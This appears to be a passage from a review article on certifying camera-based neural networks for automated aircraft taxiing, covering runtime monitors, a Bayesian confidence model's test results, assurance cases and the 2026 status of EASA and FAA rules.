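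A taxiing network that outputs only CTE and the heading error (HE) gives two numbers for two unknowns, which leaves no extra output to check them against. If it located the centerline and both edges of the pavement, a program could check the distances between them. A side stripe mistaken for the centerline would be too close to one edge. The check would fail only if the network got all three lines wrong in a consistent way, or if snow hid them.

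The network also estimates its own uncertainty. Such an estimate is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time. Valentin and colleagues found good calibration on their landing images, but they warn that a network can be confident and badly wrong on images unlike its training images, so they added the geometric check.

### From test results to an assurance case

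To get a regulator's approval, the applicant has to present a written argument, called an assurance case, that the system is safe enough for its job, with evidence for each step. A pass rate alone isn't enough. For taxiing, the main claim could be that the aircraft stays on the pavement in stated conditions. That claim depends on smaller ones, for example that the test runs covered those conditions and that rendered images are a fair substitute for real ones.

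Asaadi and colleagues attach a probability to one such claim, that the aircraft is within 2 m of the centerline. They calculate it continuously during taxiing with a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that updates its probabilities at each time step as new evidence arrives. It works as follows:

1. The model divides the width of the runway into nine bands, seven of which lie within 2 m of the line.
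2. From the previous band and the taxiing network's previous estimates of CTE and HE, it predicts the aircraft's current band.
3. A set of 280 decision trees, trained on labeled pictures, estimates the band from the current picture. If an outlier detector flags the picture, the model relies on it less.
4. The model adds up the probabilities of the seven inner bands. The total is its confidence in the claim.

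It also looks ahead six steps of 0.33 seconds, or about 2 seconds. Asaadi and colleagues based this period on the time an aircraft takes to leave the runway after it passes the 2 m limit.

In one simulated scenario, the model was about 95% confident that the aircraft was within 2 m. The paper treats that claim as false once the probability of being outside reaches 30%, and the system continues, slows down or stops based on the result. Engineers chose 30% to balance the risk of leaving the runway against stopping too often. This operating threshold does not indicate what failure rate a regulator would accept.

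Asaadi and colleagues checked the model against the true position in conditions that neither it nor the taxiing network had seen in training:

| Test condition | Offsets beyond 2 m caught by the taxiing network | Offsets beyond 2 m caught by the model | Acceptable positions that the model rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 7:30 am | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Clear, 10:15 am | 87% | 100% | 0% |
| Overcast, 7:30 am | 85% | 100% | 0% |
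| Overcast, 12:15 pm | 1% | 99% | 20% |
| Clear, 11:45 am | 20% | 80% | 2% |

The model did much better than the network, even though both use the same images. The comparison slightly favors the model, because it raises an alarm at a probability of 30%, while the network's estimate has to exceed 2 m. Even with this advantage, the model missed a fifth of the positions beyond the limit at 11:45 am.

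These scores measure how well the model separates good positions from bad ones, but not whether 95% confidence is right 95% of the time. Valentin and colleagues apply that test of calibration to their landing network. Without it, an engineer can use the model's confidence to trigger a stop but shouldn't enter it in an assurance case as a probability.

The model may also have a flaw in how it handles inputs unlike its training data. Asaadi and colleagues say that it spreads its probability evenly for these inputs. If that means evenly over the nine bands, the seven inner ones get 7/9, or 78%, and the probability of being outside is only 22%. This is below the 30% threshold, so the claim would stand and the aircraft would carry on even though the model's output contained no information about its position. Spreading the probability evenly over the width of the runway would avoid this, because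 the outer bands are much wider. On a runway 20 m wide, the probability of being outside would be 80%.

The researchers report that they deployed the display of this measure for a safety observer crew, which suggests that they meant it for a test aircraft, but all the published results come from a flight simulator.

By contrast, the main claim of Cofer's assurance case is that the aircraft stays safe even if the network is wrong, so the argument depends mostly on the monitors, the logic that selects between them and the brakes. The argument therefore needs far less evidence about the network. A simulated failure rate would mainly help to predict how often the monitors have to intervene.

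### Why more test runs are not enough

Transport aircraft must meet a target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours (Valentin et al., 2026). Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence through testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. Rolling off a taxiway at 5 m/s would probably count as less than catastrophic, so the target would be looser. But demonstrating even a rate of one failure per 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours of taxiing without a failure.

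The simulated networks are far from that. Fremont and colleagues' best retrained network left the runway in 0.5% of its 30-second runs, or about 0.6 times an hour. The runs started from harder positions than those in normal operation, so the true rate would be lower, but it would have to be hundreds of times lower.

For ordinary aviation software, developers also provide a second kind of evidence. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, they show that the program meets its requirements and does nothing else. They trace each part of the code to a requirement and check that the tests exercise all the code, because untested code may contain an unintended function.

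This check is almost useless for a neural network. Processing a single image can run nearly every line of the program, because every image goes through the same multiplications and additions. The network's behavior comes from its learned numbers, which no engineer can trace to a requirement such as "ignore the aircraft's shadow".

### The rules in late 2026

EASA has done the most to specify what should replace this evidence, but none of its AI-specific texts that would apply to a taxiing network are binding yet.

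| EASA document | Content | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 (March 2024) | Guidance for machine learning that assists or works with people | Published, not binding |
| First rule proposal (November 2025) | General specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics | Comments closed in March; replies pending |
| Second rule proposal | Application to individual areas of aviation | To follow |
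| Proposed Concept Paper, Issue 03 (June 2026) | Adds advanced automation and more types of AI | Draft |

AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, published during EASA's AI conference that month, reports the status of the rule proposals. The European Union's AI Act doesn't fill the gap because, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), it applies to civil aviation mainly through the sector's own rules, which EASA is writing.

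How much of this applies depends on the pilot's role. EASA's Level 2 is for systems that act automatically under human oversight, which seems to fit Boeing's design. An aircraft that taxied with little or no supervision would be Level 3, which only the 2026 draft covers.

Issue 02 lists Boeing's auto-taxi system among its use cases, and its approach would affect a taxiing network in at least three ways.

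The developer has to define the system's operating conditions, meaning where and when it may operate. For TaxiNet, "daylight, no rain" would be a poor definition, because the aircraft's own shadow caused failures on clear afternoons. A better one would limit the angle between the sun and the aircraft's heading and exclude places where the centerline is missing.

The training and test data also have to represent those conditions. EASA managed a two-year project, MLEAP, on how developers can show that their data are representative and that a model will generalize to new inputs. The European Union's Horizon Europe program funded it. The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of conditions. Twelve daylight hours, six cloud types and ten stretches of runway make 720 combinations, so even 4,000 test runs give an average of fewer than six per combination. A developer would need either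 many more runs or a good argument that the network behaves similarly in some of the combinations.

Finally, the guidance calls for monitoring during operation. Valentin and colleagues (2026) identify three targets in it: the input, the output and the network's internal representation of the scene. Taxiing research has early versions of all three. SCOD flags unfamiliar images, Cofer's monitors compare the aircraft's position with limits, and Păsăreanu and colleagues' activation rules check for neuron patterns associated with wrong estimates. Nobody has yet shown that such monitors are reliable enough on real taxi footage.

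The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is a plan for developing methods and sets no requirements that a taxiing system could meet. It distinguishes between systems that finish learning before they enter service and systems that keep learning afterward. All the taxiing networks studied so far are of the first, simpler kind, with fixed behavior.

Future Transport News' *Daedalean concludes joint FAA project on neural network based runway landing guidance* describes a study of whether EASA's learning-assurance process would satisfy the intent of the FAA's own. The project's landing network recognized a runway outside its training set from almost 5 km away. This account comes from Daedalean, the developer, and one new runway is little evidence of how the network would do at others.

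ARP6983, known in Europe as ED-324, is a joint standard from a group representing two standards organizations, SAE and EUROCAE. It describes a development process for aviation products that contain machine learning. It isn't law, and a developer can rely on it for approval only where the regulator accepts it.

EASA can write special conditions to certify a single product before the general rules are in place, and its AI program manager said that one AI-based system for detecting air traffic might be certified in early 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. Continuous safety assessment would follow once the system was in service. A taxiing system could take the same route, but it would probably need stronger evidence because it would control the aircraft rather than just detect traffic.

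### Current programs and their failures

Boeing has the best-documented program for automated taxiing on a real aircraft. EASA (2025) lists a two-hour session on the program, under the name BEACON, at its August 2025 conference. Boeing plans more laboratory tests and field demonstrations, and may later test the system on a commercial jetliner.

Other companies work on related problems. In January 2024, Xwing demonstrated a Cessna that can taxi, take off, fly and land without human input, according to AFRL's *AFWERX Autonomy Prime, Xwing partner for autonomous flight demonstration*. This is not necessarily evidence about vision, because an aircraft can taxi automatically without steering by camera, for instance by using precise GPS. A³, an Airbus research unit, contributed to the 2025 landing study by Valentin, Katz and colleagues.

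Boeing was more open about failures in 2020, when it gave the Berkeley team a trained copy of TaxiNet and the team published how often and where the network failed. In its 2025 article, Boeing doesn't say whether there were any failures. To make the new trials comparable with the simulator studies, Boeing would have to publish the number and length of the automatic runs, the light and weather, the largest distance from the centerline in each run, and the reason for every pilot takeover.
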